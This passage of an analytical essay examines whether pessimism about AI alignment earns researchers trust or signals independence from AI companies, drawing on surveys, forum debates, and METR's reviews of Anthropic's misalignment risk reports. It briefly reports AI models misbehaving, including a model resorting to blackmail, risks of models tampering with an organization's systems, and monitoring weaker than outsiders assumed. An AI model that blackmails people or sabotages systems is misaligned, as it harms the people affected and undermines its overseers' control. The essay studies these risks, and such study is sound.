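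Two direct replications supported the result, but it depends on the word "optimistic". In *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, Miller, Park and colleagues (2021) asked about half of 331 undergraduates the original question, and these students recommended optimism, as in the earlier studies. They asked the rest how the person should *estimate the likelihood* of success, with answers from "greatly underestimate" to "greatly overestimate". This group leaned towards underestimating. In later studies, people still recommended feeling optimistic and even thinking optimistically, but they didn't want anyone to overestimate the odds.

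The difference matters for alignment because a p(doom) or a time to success is an estimate of odds. An audience could consistently prefer a researcher who is cheerful but whose estimates lean pessimistic. The students' lean was small, however, about a quarter of a point on a scale from −2 to +2. It was also advice about what would be good for someone awaiting a result. Neither Armor and colleagues nor Miller and colleagues asked participants which forecaster they would trust.

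How much optimism people want from someone also depends on the job that person is doing. Tenney, Logg and Moore, in *Too optimistic about optimism*, found that participants recommended more optimism to people carrying out a decision than to people still making one. In one of their stories, a heart patient needed motivation for rehabilitation. Alignment researchers often do both jobs. The leader of a team two years into an agenda needs to keep people working on it, and colleagues may forgive some overconfidence. When the same person advises a funder on whether to start an agenda, a hopeful estimate may look like salesmanship.

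### Excitement as a reason for distrust

Some people in the AI safety community judge others by whether they seem worried enough. In 2025 Michael Dickens, a writer in effective altruism, posted a list of reasons he found it hard to trust that AI safety people really care about safety. Some concerned broken promises by AI companies or researchers' financial interests, and one concerned mood. Dickens recalled that when the research group METR projected how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete would grow, people called the projection "exciting".

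Dickens reasoned roughly that faster progress may bring the end of humanity closer, and that a person who had really absorbed this would not be excited by evidence of faster progress. Dickens therefore didn't trust the thinking of people who were excited to lead them to actions that reduce the risk. Dickens later looked for the posts, which had been on Twitter, and couldn't find them.

Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, partly agreed with the point about mood, but said that anyone who felt the full emotional weight of each advance would burn out fairly fast, so the people who remain in the field mostly don't feel it. Nanda also thought the excitement had an innocent explanation, since METR had more precisely measured something that was already happening, on a very important question.

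Nanda described colleagues at DeepMind and other companies who had joined because the arguments about AI risk convinced them. They worried aloud that their current work wasn't focused enough on the risk, and some willingly gave up credit for work they thought useful. Nanda would be "completely shocked" if half of them weren't highly motivated to reduce that risk, but thought it reasonable to be more skeptical of senior leaders.

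Nanda has a stake in the answer, and acknowledged this by adding "to whatever degree you trust my judgement". The argument about burnout doesn't depend on Nanda's testimony. If dread drives people out of the field, the most experienced researchers will tend to be calm, and an audience that interprets calm as indifference will distrust them for the trait that helped them stay. It is also easier to display dread briefly than to sustain it throughout a career.

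Dickens was judging a mood rather than a forecast, so the post shows that at least one reader rewards visible worry, but not that anyone rewards pessimistic forecasts.

In fact, Dickens seemed to expect pessimism to make some readers less trusting. The post ends with reasons why they might not trust its writer either. One is pessimism about the companies' plans for aligning superintelligence, since Dickens thought that following those plans had a two in three chance of ending in catastrophe.

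Jaime Sevilla, one of Dickens's examples in the same discussion, is a better test of whether alignment pessimism is enough to earn trust. Sevilla is the director of Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, and had written that robust alignment is unlikely, which is pessimistic by most standards. Sevilla had also put the chance that AI ends up bad for humans overall at 15%, said violent takeover was not a great concern, and supported faster development so that people alive today could benefit sooner.

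Dickens praised Sevilla's openness but still counted these views as a reason for distrust, and another commenter concluded that extinction risk was not among Sevilla's main motives. Nanda disagreed and thought Sevilla's concern about the risk was sincere. Much of their argument was about how much risk Sevilla would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Sevilla's belief that alignment will probably go badly did little to reassure the critics, because Sevilla didn't draw the conclusion they thought should follow from it.

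### Different audiences, different rewards

Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, gave the fullest account of what various groups reward. In a 2023 discussion on the EA Forum, he guessed at each group's "myopic" incentives, meaning the money and approval that a view brings in the short run, whether or not it is true. His guesses concern p(doom) and talk of AI risk more than the difficulty of alignment.

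| Audience | What Bensinger thought it rewarded |
| --- | --- |
| Machine learning researchers | Arguing that AI isn't dangerous, or admitting only minor risks |
| Academics in general | Sounding normal, and mostly ignoring the subject |
| Journalists | Sensational claims, more often bad than good, as far as respectability allows |
| Technology enthusiasts of the kind MIRI grew out of | Optimism about technology, though less firmly about AI than 20 years earlier |
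| Effective altruists around 2010 | Not worrying much about AI |
| Effective altruists in 2023 | A medium-sized p(doom), lower than MIRI's |
| Particular groups of friends | Anything from dismissing the risk to a p(doom) above 90% |

Bensinger thought the pressure within machine learning mattered most. The field is far larger than the AI safety community, and outsiders would naturally defer to its members as the experts. Someone who put the chance of doom at even 10% could sound crazy there. Among effective altruists, the same estimate would have seemed respectable and moderate, because the movement's leaders and largest funders had become very worried. In some circles of friends, it would have made the speaker look naive.

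Bensinger worked for MIRI and so had a reason to see things this way. If the rewards for pessimism peak below MIRI's figures, MIRI's staff can't be holding their views for the rewards. But the account is specific enough that other people could notice if it were wrong, and it doesn't flatter MIRI's allies, whose views it attributes partly to a wish to look like their funders. Bensinger also didn't claim that the incentives were powerful. Incentives overall, at least among intellectuals, probably favoured producing arguments against AI risk, and Bensinger thought the arguments were accessible enough for people to judge on their merits.

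The change within effective altruism is the most telling evidence. If pessimism were impressive in itself, it should have impressed effective altruists in 2010 too. In Bensinger's account, it sounded "weird and crankish" then and became respectable as people with money and standing came to share it. On that reading, the movement rewards agreement with its leaders and would reward optimism if they became optimistic. The Amazon votes fit this explanation, as does the theory that forecasters who want to look competent lean towards what everybody already expects.

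If an audience most admires a medium p(doom), researchers have a reason to move their public forecasts towards it, whether that makes them sound more worried or less. Suppose five researchers have private p(doom)s of 2%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 90%, their audience most admires 20%, and each moves halfway towards it in public. They will say 11%, 12.5%, 20%, 40% and 55%. The two least worried now sound gloomier than they are, as the claim about credibility predicts. But the two most worried have lowered their forecasts by more, so the average falls from about 35% to 28%. With fewer extreme pessimists in the group, the average could have risen.

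The average estimate is also not always the most rewarded. In a forum where two thirds of readers have a p(doom) of 15% and the other third have 90%, the average is 40%, but a post that argues for 40% may please nobody. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that, for books that divided their readers, reviews near the average rating did worse than reviews on either side of it. A writer on such a forum can safely argue for an estimate near 15% or near 90%, and which is more attractive may depend on which readers do the hiring.

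It is hard to tell from forum votes whether readers reward pessimism or views they already hold. The 526 points for Yudkowsky and colleagues' anniversary post could reflect its gloom, its arguments, its writers' fame or the number of readers who already agreed. No known study compares how AI safety employers or funders treat equally good candidates with different forecasts.

Amabile's method could be used to test this. An experimenter could take one essay about a research agenda, change only the stated chance of success, and ask alignment researchers, machine learning engineers and grantmakers how competent and unbiased the writer seems. The readers would give their own estimates beforehand. If readers trust writers who agree with them, they will rate the writer highest when the stated chance is closest to their own estimate. If pessimism itself earns trust, even optimists will give the pessimistic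 writer higher ratings.

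## Whether pessimism shows independence from industry

People may also trust a pessimist because they doubt that anyone with a stake in an AI company would say alignment is very hard. Saying so is evidence of independence only if people with such a stake say it less often than others do.

### What company staff stand to lose

An alignment researcher at a large AI company usually has a good salary, shares in the company and a career that depends on the goodwill of colleagues there. All of these are worth more if the company can keep building and selling more capable models.

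However, their shares give most staff little reason to misreport a forecast. Suppose a researcher holds $2 million in shares, which would lose half their value if governments became so pessimistic about alignment that they halted development. If one pessimistic statement makes a halt more likely by one in 100,000, it costs the researcher $10 on average. The researcher has more reason to worry about angering a manager. The shares probably influence forecasts more through wishful thinking, since people like to believe that their work will succeed and their savings are safe. People who think the companies are bound to fail at alignment are also less likely to join them and more likely to leave. Company staff could therefore be more optimistic than other people even if they all report their forecasts honestly.

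Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that outsiders who evaluate the company shouldn't own equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. Its own alignment researchers can't meet that standard.

But alignment teams also have a reason to emphasize how hard the problem is, because they compete with other teams for staff and computing power. Hubinger argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that researchers should deliberately create misaligned models to study, partly because evidence that the hard problems are real helps persuade the rest of the world to invest in solving them. He may well be right, but an alignment lead who says the worst problems lie ahead is also making the case for a larger alignment team. Readers who distrust company safety staff because of their finances, as Dickens does, are assuming that staff are influenced more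 by their shares in the company than by their team's budget.

### Are people outside the companies gloomier?

If company money makes people optimistic, university researchers should sound more like safety researchers than like engineers in industry. Field (2025) surveyed all three groups for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailing 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. Of these, 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

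Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements were about AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average ratings for the five statements most directly about risk.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
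| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

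Academics were closer to industry than to the safety researchers on eight of the nine statements. The exception was a statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, which all three groups mostly disagreed with, industry most of all. Across all nine, the academics' average differed from industry's by about 0.2 points and from the safety researchers' by about one point. Academics were a little more relaxed than industry about turning AIs off and about how far away AGI is.

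In this sample, working outside industry didn't make people much more pessimistic, and something else set the safety researchers apart. Field suspects that many skeptics don't know the arguments. Of the participants who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off our AIs, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and when Field gave participants a short passage on AI risk, their answers barely changed. Safety researchers have their own career interest in the danger being real.

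The survey is a weak test, though. The averages come from only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry. "Industry" included anyone who does AI engineering or research at a company, but an engineer who improves a retailer's recommendations has little stake in whether superintelligence is safe. Some academics also hope for a job or a grant from an AI company. None of the survey's nine statements was about how hard alignment is.

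*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an older and much larger survey, did cover that question. In October 2023, it collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Some respondents were shown a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. Of these, 36% rated this problem "harder" than other problems in AI, and another 21% rated it "much harder".

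That makes the milder statement poor evidence of independence. In the earlier example, the audience starts out 70% confident that a speaker is independent. If every independent speaker calls alignment harder than other AI problems, and speakers with industry ties do so as often as the AI authors did, hearing this statement raises the audience's confidence only to 80%. Under the same assumptions, hearing "much harder" raises it to 92%. Both figures are too high, because many independent people would say neither. The comparison suggests that a more extreme statement, such as "alignment will almost certainly fail", could distinguish the groups better, provided that industry speakers rarely make it.

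Many AI researchers may not see pessimism as a sign of independence. More than half of the 671 researchers Grace and colleagues asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. They answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so opinion may have changed a good deal since. Field's survey is more recent, but it doesn't show how opinion about the difficulty of alignment has changed.

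### When companies give the warning

The heads of AI companies also warn about the danger. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

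Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding their results.

Since executives also say that AI could escape human control, a speaker who says only that doesn't show independence from the companies. Saying that alignment is very hard might still show it, because Altman and Brockman's plan assumes that a company could demonstrate adequate safeguards at each step, which a committed alignment pessimist would doubt.

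Critics often say that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe are a kind of marketing, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. A related charge is that the companies want regulation because they can afford it. A compulsory safety audit that costs, say, $10 million would have little effect on Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up.

Bass (2026) made an elaborate version of the second charge on X. By Bass's figures, the Anthropic stock held by Good Ventures, a foundation connected with the investor Dustin Moskovitz, rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass claims that the foundation is the main funder of a network that includes METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Bass argues that as Anthropic grows, the network has more money to spend on warnings, the warnings increase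 demand for regulation, and the regulation favors Anthropic.

One objection to the theory that pessimism is marketing is that Yudkowsky was worried about alignment in the early 2000s, when no company had anything like today's models to sell. This shows that companies didn't invent the idea to promote their models, but they could still have found it useful later. A stronger objection is that the theory predicts warnings that AI is dangerous but safest in the speaker's hands. It doesn't easily explain why Hubinger would say in public that alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem, which is unlikely to reassure a customer or a regulator.

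The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic fits either view. A limit on capability would restrict the leading companies first, so it would be an odd way to crush smaller rivals. But whoever proposes the limit can also suggest how capability is measured. It would be more telling if a company supported a rule that hurt it more than its competitors.

Bass's account also doesn't require anyone to be insincere. It could describe a selection effect, in which a donor who became rich from Anthropic and worries about AI naturally funds other people who share that worry, and all of them believe what they say. But to an audience that accepts the account, a gloomy forecast signals membership in the network. Critics have already raised this suspicion about some evaluators, attacking them for close ties to effective altruism, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

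### Two alignment leads at one company

Hubinger and Jan Leike both lead alignment work at Anthropic, so their financial interests are probably similar. In November 2025 Hubinger published his post arguing that alignment remains hard. Two months later Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", and wrote that he had never been more optimistic about alignment.

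Hubinger thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", and Leike reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned over six months of 2025, as measured by tests in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Both say that alignment is still fairly easy because people can read and understand what today's models do, and that nobody has solved the problem for models that people can't understand.

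Leike and Hubinger disagree about how much of the hard problem people must solve themselves. Leike argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and that this model can then work out how to align a superintelligence. Hubinger also wants to automate alignment research, and calls it a very good plan. But he thinks the hard problems may arise while the research still needs a lot of human work, that aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of them, and that a race between companies may leave too little time to do everything at the end.

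A reader who used pessimism to detect independence would trust Hubinger more than Leike, although the two have the same employer and much the same evidence. Leike's career fits this test particularly badly. While at OpenAI, he told 80,000 Hours that the approach there was "pretty likely going to work". In May 2024 he resigned and publicly accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic, where he is still an optimist. His optimism outlasted his job at OpenAI, so it can't have been mere loyalty to that company, though it has suited both employers.

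The two posts also show some of what company researchers say to each other. Hubinger adapted his from a document he had written for colleagues about a month earlier, so he wasn't expressing pessimism only to outsiders. He also reported that he had become less worried about one risk. In early 2024 he had put the chance of catastrophic misalignment arising just from a model's initial training to predict text at 5–10%, and he now puts it at 1–5%. Someone who was pessimistic only for show would have had little reason to publish the lower estimate.

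At one point in 2025, Leike became nervous enough about the misbehavior of new models to write an internal memo about it. He mentioned the memo publicly only in the 2026 post, after deciding that it "didn't age well". For a while, people inside Anthropic may therefore have heard a gloomier view from Leike than the public did. Critics of pessimism describe the opposite, with researchers sounding gloomier in public than in private. This is only one memo, though, and Leike may have thought it was too rough to publish.

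### Giving something up

Daniel Kokotajlo gave much better evidence of independence than any forecast could. When he left OpenAI's governance team in 2024, the company was asking departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, as Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that June. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares.

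His refusal is a costly signal in roughly Spence's sense. The money would have been worth the same to anyone, but the freedom to criticize OpenAI was worth most to someone who had criticisms to make. A person who only wanted to look independent could have signed, kept the shares and posted pessimistic forecasts that didn't mention the company.

The signal is better evidence of Kokotajlo's independence from OpenAI in 2024 than of the accuracy of his forecasts. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, where his reputation depends partly on people taking early dates for advanced AI seriously. He therefore has a different stake now, though he may be right about those dates.

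Resignations are harder to judge. Someone who gives up a high salary with no other job in view has clearly made a sacrifice, but someone who leaves with vested shares and a new job waiting may have given up very little, and will still get richer if the old employer does well. Even a large sacrifice won't persuade everyone. Bass, for example, cited Coxon as a product of Anthropic's network even though Coxon had just left the company in protest.

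Sacrifices such as resigning also give a skewed picture of what independent people think. An employee who believes that alignment is going well has no particular reason to quit in protest or to refuse an agreement not to criticize the company. Suppose that of 100 equally honest employees, 20 are pessimists and 80 are optimists, and five of the pessimists resign publicly. An audience that trusts only people who have resigned will hear five pessimists and no optimists. Leike is an exception, because he resigned over OpenAI's behavior, not because he thought the problem was hopeless.

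### Evaluators and the people who fund them

Outside evaluators are supposed to provide independence without anyone having to resign, but their funding can complicate this. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, disclosed in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

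An audience can use such figures only if it knows whether the funding gives an organization reason to be more or less critical of AI companies. If Anthropic's value collapsed, some of Transluce's donors would presumably have less to give, so Transluce has a reason to criticize the company less. But donors who made their money in AI and give it to an organization that looks for faults in AI systems may want it to find them.

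Disclosure rules can also miss other ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which Transluce's policy follows. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and its funding rules let donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back.

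Evaluators like this would have reasons to be lenient, so an unfavorable verdict from one is more informative than a favorable one. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best recent examples. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions, citing recent security incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes then assessed the company's case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

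Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on material that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

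Jurkovic and colleagues neither endorsed the report, which could have pleased Anthropic, nor called the risk high, which could have pleased the company's critics. This makes it harder to dismiss their review as an attempt to win over one side. It also counts against Bass's claim that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, though a defender of that claim could point out that METR accepted the conclusion that mattered most to the company. But a mixed verdict doesn't prove independence, because Morris's model predicts that an adviser suspected of bias in both directions will drift towards the middle. The review's reasons are more useful than its tone, because if limited capability is what keeps the risk low, the risk should rise as models improve unless the safeguards improve as well.

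Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or block its publication, but did neither. METR changed some wording and clarified a few points in response to the company's comments, but kept its conclusions. Readers can't know about reviews that a company has blocked, so a criticism published under such terms is better evidence of the evaluator's willingness to criticize than of how often companies accept criticism. In May 2026, METR also tried to make its revisions visible by publishing both the original and updated versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026).

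METR had better access for two further assessments in November 2026, and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But readers can't check the most important evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust METR, much as they would a researcher who offers only a forecast.

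## The dispute over MIRI's pessimism: signal, selection or sincere argument

The usual suspicion about MIRI is that something other than the evidence makes it so pessimistic. Hardly anyone suspects it of optimism on behalf of AI companies, because it sells no AI products and wants the companies that do to stop. One possible explanation for its pessimism is that sounding serious brings credibility. There are four main alternatives: optimists may not join the field, the case for doom may have attracted more work than the case against it, pessimists may have grown attached to their past reasoning, or a single assumption may make the people who hold it pessimistic about many questions at once. Versions of all five explanations have come up since 2021, often in arguments about something else.

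### The 2021 discussion

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions in a chat room where everyone else was anonymous by default, even to MIRI. He asked the invitees for their own thoughts rather than what somebody else might think. MIRI (2021) posted an edited transcript on its blog on November 11 as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.

Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. Asked about the AI safety community, he said its work seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He made a few exceptions, including Paul Christiano, whose ideas he thought were all wrong but at least addressed the foundations. He blamed incentives for much of the rest. People like projects they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper, he said, and that rules out real research from the start.

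Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected on LessWrong that newcomers would take Yudkowsky's word that nobody was doing valuable work. Shimi had mentored three people who wrongly thought they needed advanced mathematics to contribute, and said that MIRI's attitude had put off machine learning researchers for years. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky was speaking in good faith, and that many sciences are unhealthy partly because people feel social pressure not to say that their own field is in a bad state.

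Shimi and Yudkowsky had been arguing partly about different claims. Shimi had understood Yudkowsky to mean that other researchers were only pretending to care about alignment. After the exchange, Shimi thought he meant that their work, even when interesting, wasn't bringing a solution much closer. The first claim is about who deserves trust, and the second is about how far the field has to go. A listener can easily mistake the second for the first, so a pessimist may gain or lose standing without trying to. Yudkowsky seems to have lost some here, since a couple of people wrote to Shimi privately to say they were annoyed too.

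### "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky posted "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive, and proposed that people work to raise the odds slightly and count that as a more dignified way to die. One reader said the post had helped end their hope that the experts would handle the problem, and resolved to try to solve alignment. Another said their brother had decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky, a respected figure in the field, struck him as an alarmist with a "culty" manner.

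In June Yudkowsky followed this with *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect failure. The essay argues that, with current techniques, the field is not on course to build even an AI that can be trusted not to kill everyone. It does not claim that alignment is impossible.

Near the end, Yudkowsky wrote that other people could not have produced such a list, and that this showed they were unlikely to contribute much. This is about as close as anyone in the dispute comes to treating pessimism as a credential. But his test is whether a researcher can find the dangers unaided, so an optimist could pass it by listing them and then explaining why they are manageable.

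Christiano did something similar in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agreed that many safety projects miss the key difficulties and that the world might respond badly even to a risk everyone acknowledged. But he thought that researchers could learn a lot from experiments before the stakes became critical, and that Yudkowsky's confidence went far beyond his arguments. He also rejected the test, noting that his own organization had published a report with at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, about half of which weren't on Yudkowsky's list.

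In the discussion that followed, Christiano put the chance of losing control of the future in this way at about 20%, as opposed to 99.99%. One reader was relieved, having expected a figure anywhere from 30 to 90%. Christiano also said he had put the agreements first partly so that nobody would think he was saying everything was fine. A researcher would do the same whether he wanted to look serious or only wanted readers to understand him. The reader's wrong guess shows that a worried tone can lead people to think a writer's estimate is higher than it is, even if the writer has not exaggerated.

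Another commenter said they had privately written a similar list of disagreements when "AGI Ruin" came out. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked. He wondered whether people had feared the social consequences of disagreeing before Christiano did. He thought pessimists had once held back too, and that the tone had changed quickly after he became the first to say that everybody was dead. Some readers blamed Yudkowsky, saying he had taught people to expect contempt for their ideas, and one thought LessWrong held his critics to a much higher standard than his supporters. Another suspected more ordinary reasons for silence, such as feeling like a beginner. Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky at length, wanted *pessimists* to be more open about their doubts over particular research directions.

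Silence can distort the public record even if everyone who posts is sincere. Suppose a forum has ten optimists and ten pessimists. If eight pessimists but only four optimists post, two thirds of the forecasts readers see are pessimistic. Vivid writing could have a similar effect. The person who shared Christiano's response on the EA Forum, in *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky*, thought it expressed their views better than anything else they had read on the subject, but noticed it lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's post.

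### Arguments that nobody is paid to make

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why he distrusted very high estimates of AI risk. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI would be catastrophic, and that no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. Members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared this to Christian apologetics. More people work full time defending Christianity than refuting it, so even a fair-minded outsider may find the defenders better prepared.

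This mechanism doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. An engineer who finds the case for doom absurd goes back to engineering and never develops their objections beyond first reactions, for which the community already has good replies. Suppose there are 15 sound arguments for expecting catastrophe and 15 equally strong ones against. If more effort goes into finding arguments for catastrophe, so that 12 of those have been found but only three of the arguments against, a careful reader who weighs everything in print will become much too pessimistic.

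If optimists don't join the field, a survey that includes outsiders can correct for their absence. But outsiders who study the question may also be misled if optimists leave their arguments undeveloped, because nobody will have written the best case for optimism. Someone would have to pay a few skeptics to spend years developing that case.

But a lopsided literature can also mean that one side is right. A member of Samotsvety acknowledged that defenders of evolution have a similar stock of replies to creationists. Bensinger made the same point about MIRI, arguing that people may produce many arguments for a conclusion because they examined the question and found it true. He thought selection effects were real but minor here, because the debate had gone on for decades with advocates on both sides and the larger field of machine learning had its own incentives to argue against the danger.

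Sempere also suspected social rewards. He thought leaders in the San Francisco Bay Area might be treating a high p(doom) as the rational view, which would give people a strong incentive to be persuaded. His evidence was that people who move there often become more worried about AI. But they might be hearing good arguments there, or people already inclined to worry might be more likely to move. Sempere, whose own p(doom) was around 10%, warned that he was reacting largely to a circle he had known between 2016 and 2019, and that perhaps nobody still held its views.

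He also pointed out that Bensinger worked in communications at MIRI, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to contradict him. Bensinger replied that MIRI began by trying to speed up AI, and that its friends and donors were mostly technology enthusiasts. Its first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, liked its optimism but stopped giving within a few years, when he concluded that it was too pessimistic about humanity's prospects. Bensinger doubted that pessimism had brought MIRI more money than optimism would have.

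This is good evidence that MIRI didn't become pessimistic for money. At the time, pessimism put its funding at risk, and nobody there could have counted on the large donors who later came to worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about why the pessimism lasted, since those donors existed by 2023 and nobody can check how much an optimistic MIRI would have raised.

Losing Thiel's support also doesn't rule out a wish for status among peers. A small group can still admire its members for seeing what others won't, and losing a billionaire may even strengthen that admiration. Bensinger partly addressed this too, saying that MIRI's staff hadn't felt better about themselves or had more enjoyable social lives since they began speaking more openly about their pessimism in 2020, though people can win respect without enjoying themselves.

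Bensinger added that MIRI was more likely to have understated its worry in the past than to have overstated it. He was speaking as an insider, but his claim fits Yudkowsky's account of how the tone changed in 2022.

### When optimism got a name

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" that developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network, so they have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person. They called themselves AI Optimists. In a later exchange on LessWrong, Belrose offered to debate Nate Soares and mentioned work by others in "the Optimist community".

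One user asked Belrose not to invent tribes, saying that most people who had thought about alignment didn't see themselves as optimists or pessimists. The user cited the researcher Rohin Shah, who in 2019 put the chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention at 90%; Christiano, who put the total risk at 10–20%; and Scott Alexander, who put it at about a third. Another user called this "playing dumb" and said that the rationalist and effective altruist communities were plainly pessimistic and that the new label was a reaction to that.

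The two users were partly judging by different standards. A 15% chance of catastrophe is hopeful by MIRI's standards and alarming by those of most engineers. Both also thought it would be a mistake to build an identity around either forecast.

A forecast, whether optimistic or pessimistic, can be harder to change when it is part of a group's identity. Belrose said that "optimism" in their sense meant the belief that alignment is easy, together with a couple of ethical and political values. Someone who joined for the values and then saw evidence that alignment is hard would have to disappoint friends to say so. A pessimist who found a hopeful result would face the same problem. Even so, the user who had objected to the label said that some of Belrose and Pope's arguments had moved people they knew towards optimism.

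### The book and the problem of good news

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will end up with alien preferences, and that engineers will get only one try at aligning an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that the book offered parables instead of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs with AI, so they have a stake in optimism. Their essay also makes the kind of developed case against doom that Sempere had found missing.

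Barnett and colleagues' main complaint was that MIRI's theory makes no testable predictions about existing AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares cited misbehavior, such as a model resorting to blackmail, as a sign of alien drives, but treated friendly behavior as weak evidence because developers train models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office. They also thought the misbehavior looked human, not alien. They complained that MIRI had never predicted how easy it would be to make today's models behave well, yet always found its theory compatible with the results.

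However, a sincere pessimist may learn little from friendly chatbots. Suppose someone is 95% sure that alignment is hard, and thinks friendly chatbots are 90% likely if it is hard and 99% likely if it is easy. Seeing friendly chatbots should lower their confidence only to about 94.5%. If they had thought friendly chatbots only 30% likely if alignment is hard, their confidence should fall to about 85%. So it matters a great deal whether they gave the 90% estimate before or after the chatbots appeared. Misbehavior may reasonably count for more than friendliness, since developers train against it, but a pessimist should say that in advance too.

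Some readers of the essay objected that arguments about future AI can be logical instead of empirical, since dangerous behavior might not appear until systems are very capable. That may be true, but a forecast that no available evidence could change much is hard to distinguish from one held out of habit or for the sake of reputation.

Violet Hour suggested that pessimists mind being shown that they reasoned badly more than being shown that they were wrong. An optimistic result can also imply that their projects were less worthwhile than they seemed, or their community less effective. After a lucky discovery in 2030, a pessimist could still say that the forecast had been reasonable in 2022, but not after evidence that the argument had never been sound. If attachment affects how pessimists respond to good news, they should welcome the discovery and resist the evidence, even if both raise the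 chance of success equally. Barnett and colleagues might be just as reluctant to learn that their optimism had rested on a mistake.

### Growing optimism in 2026

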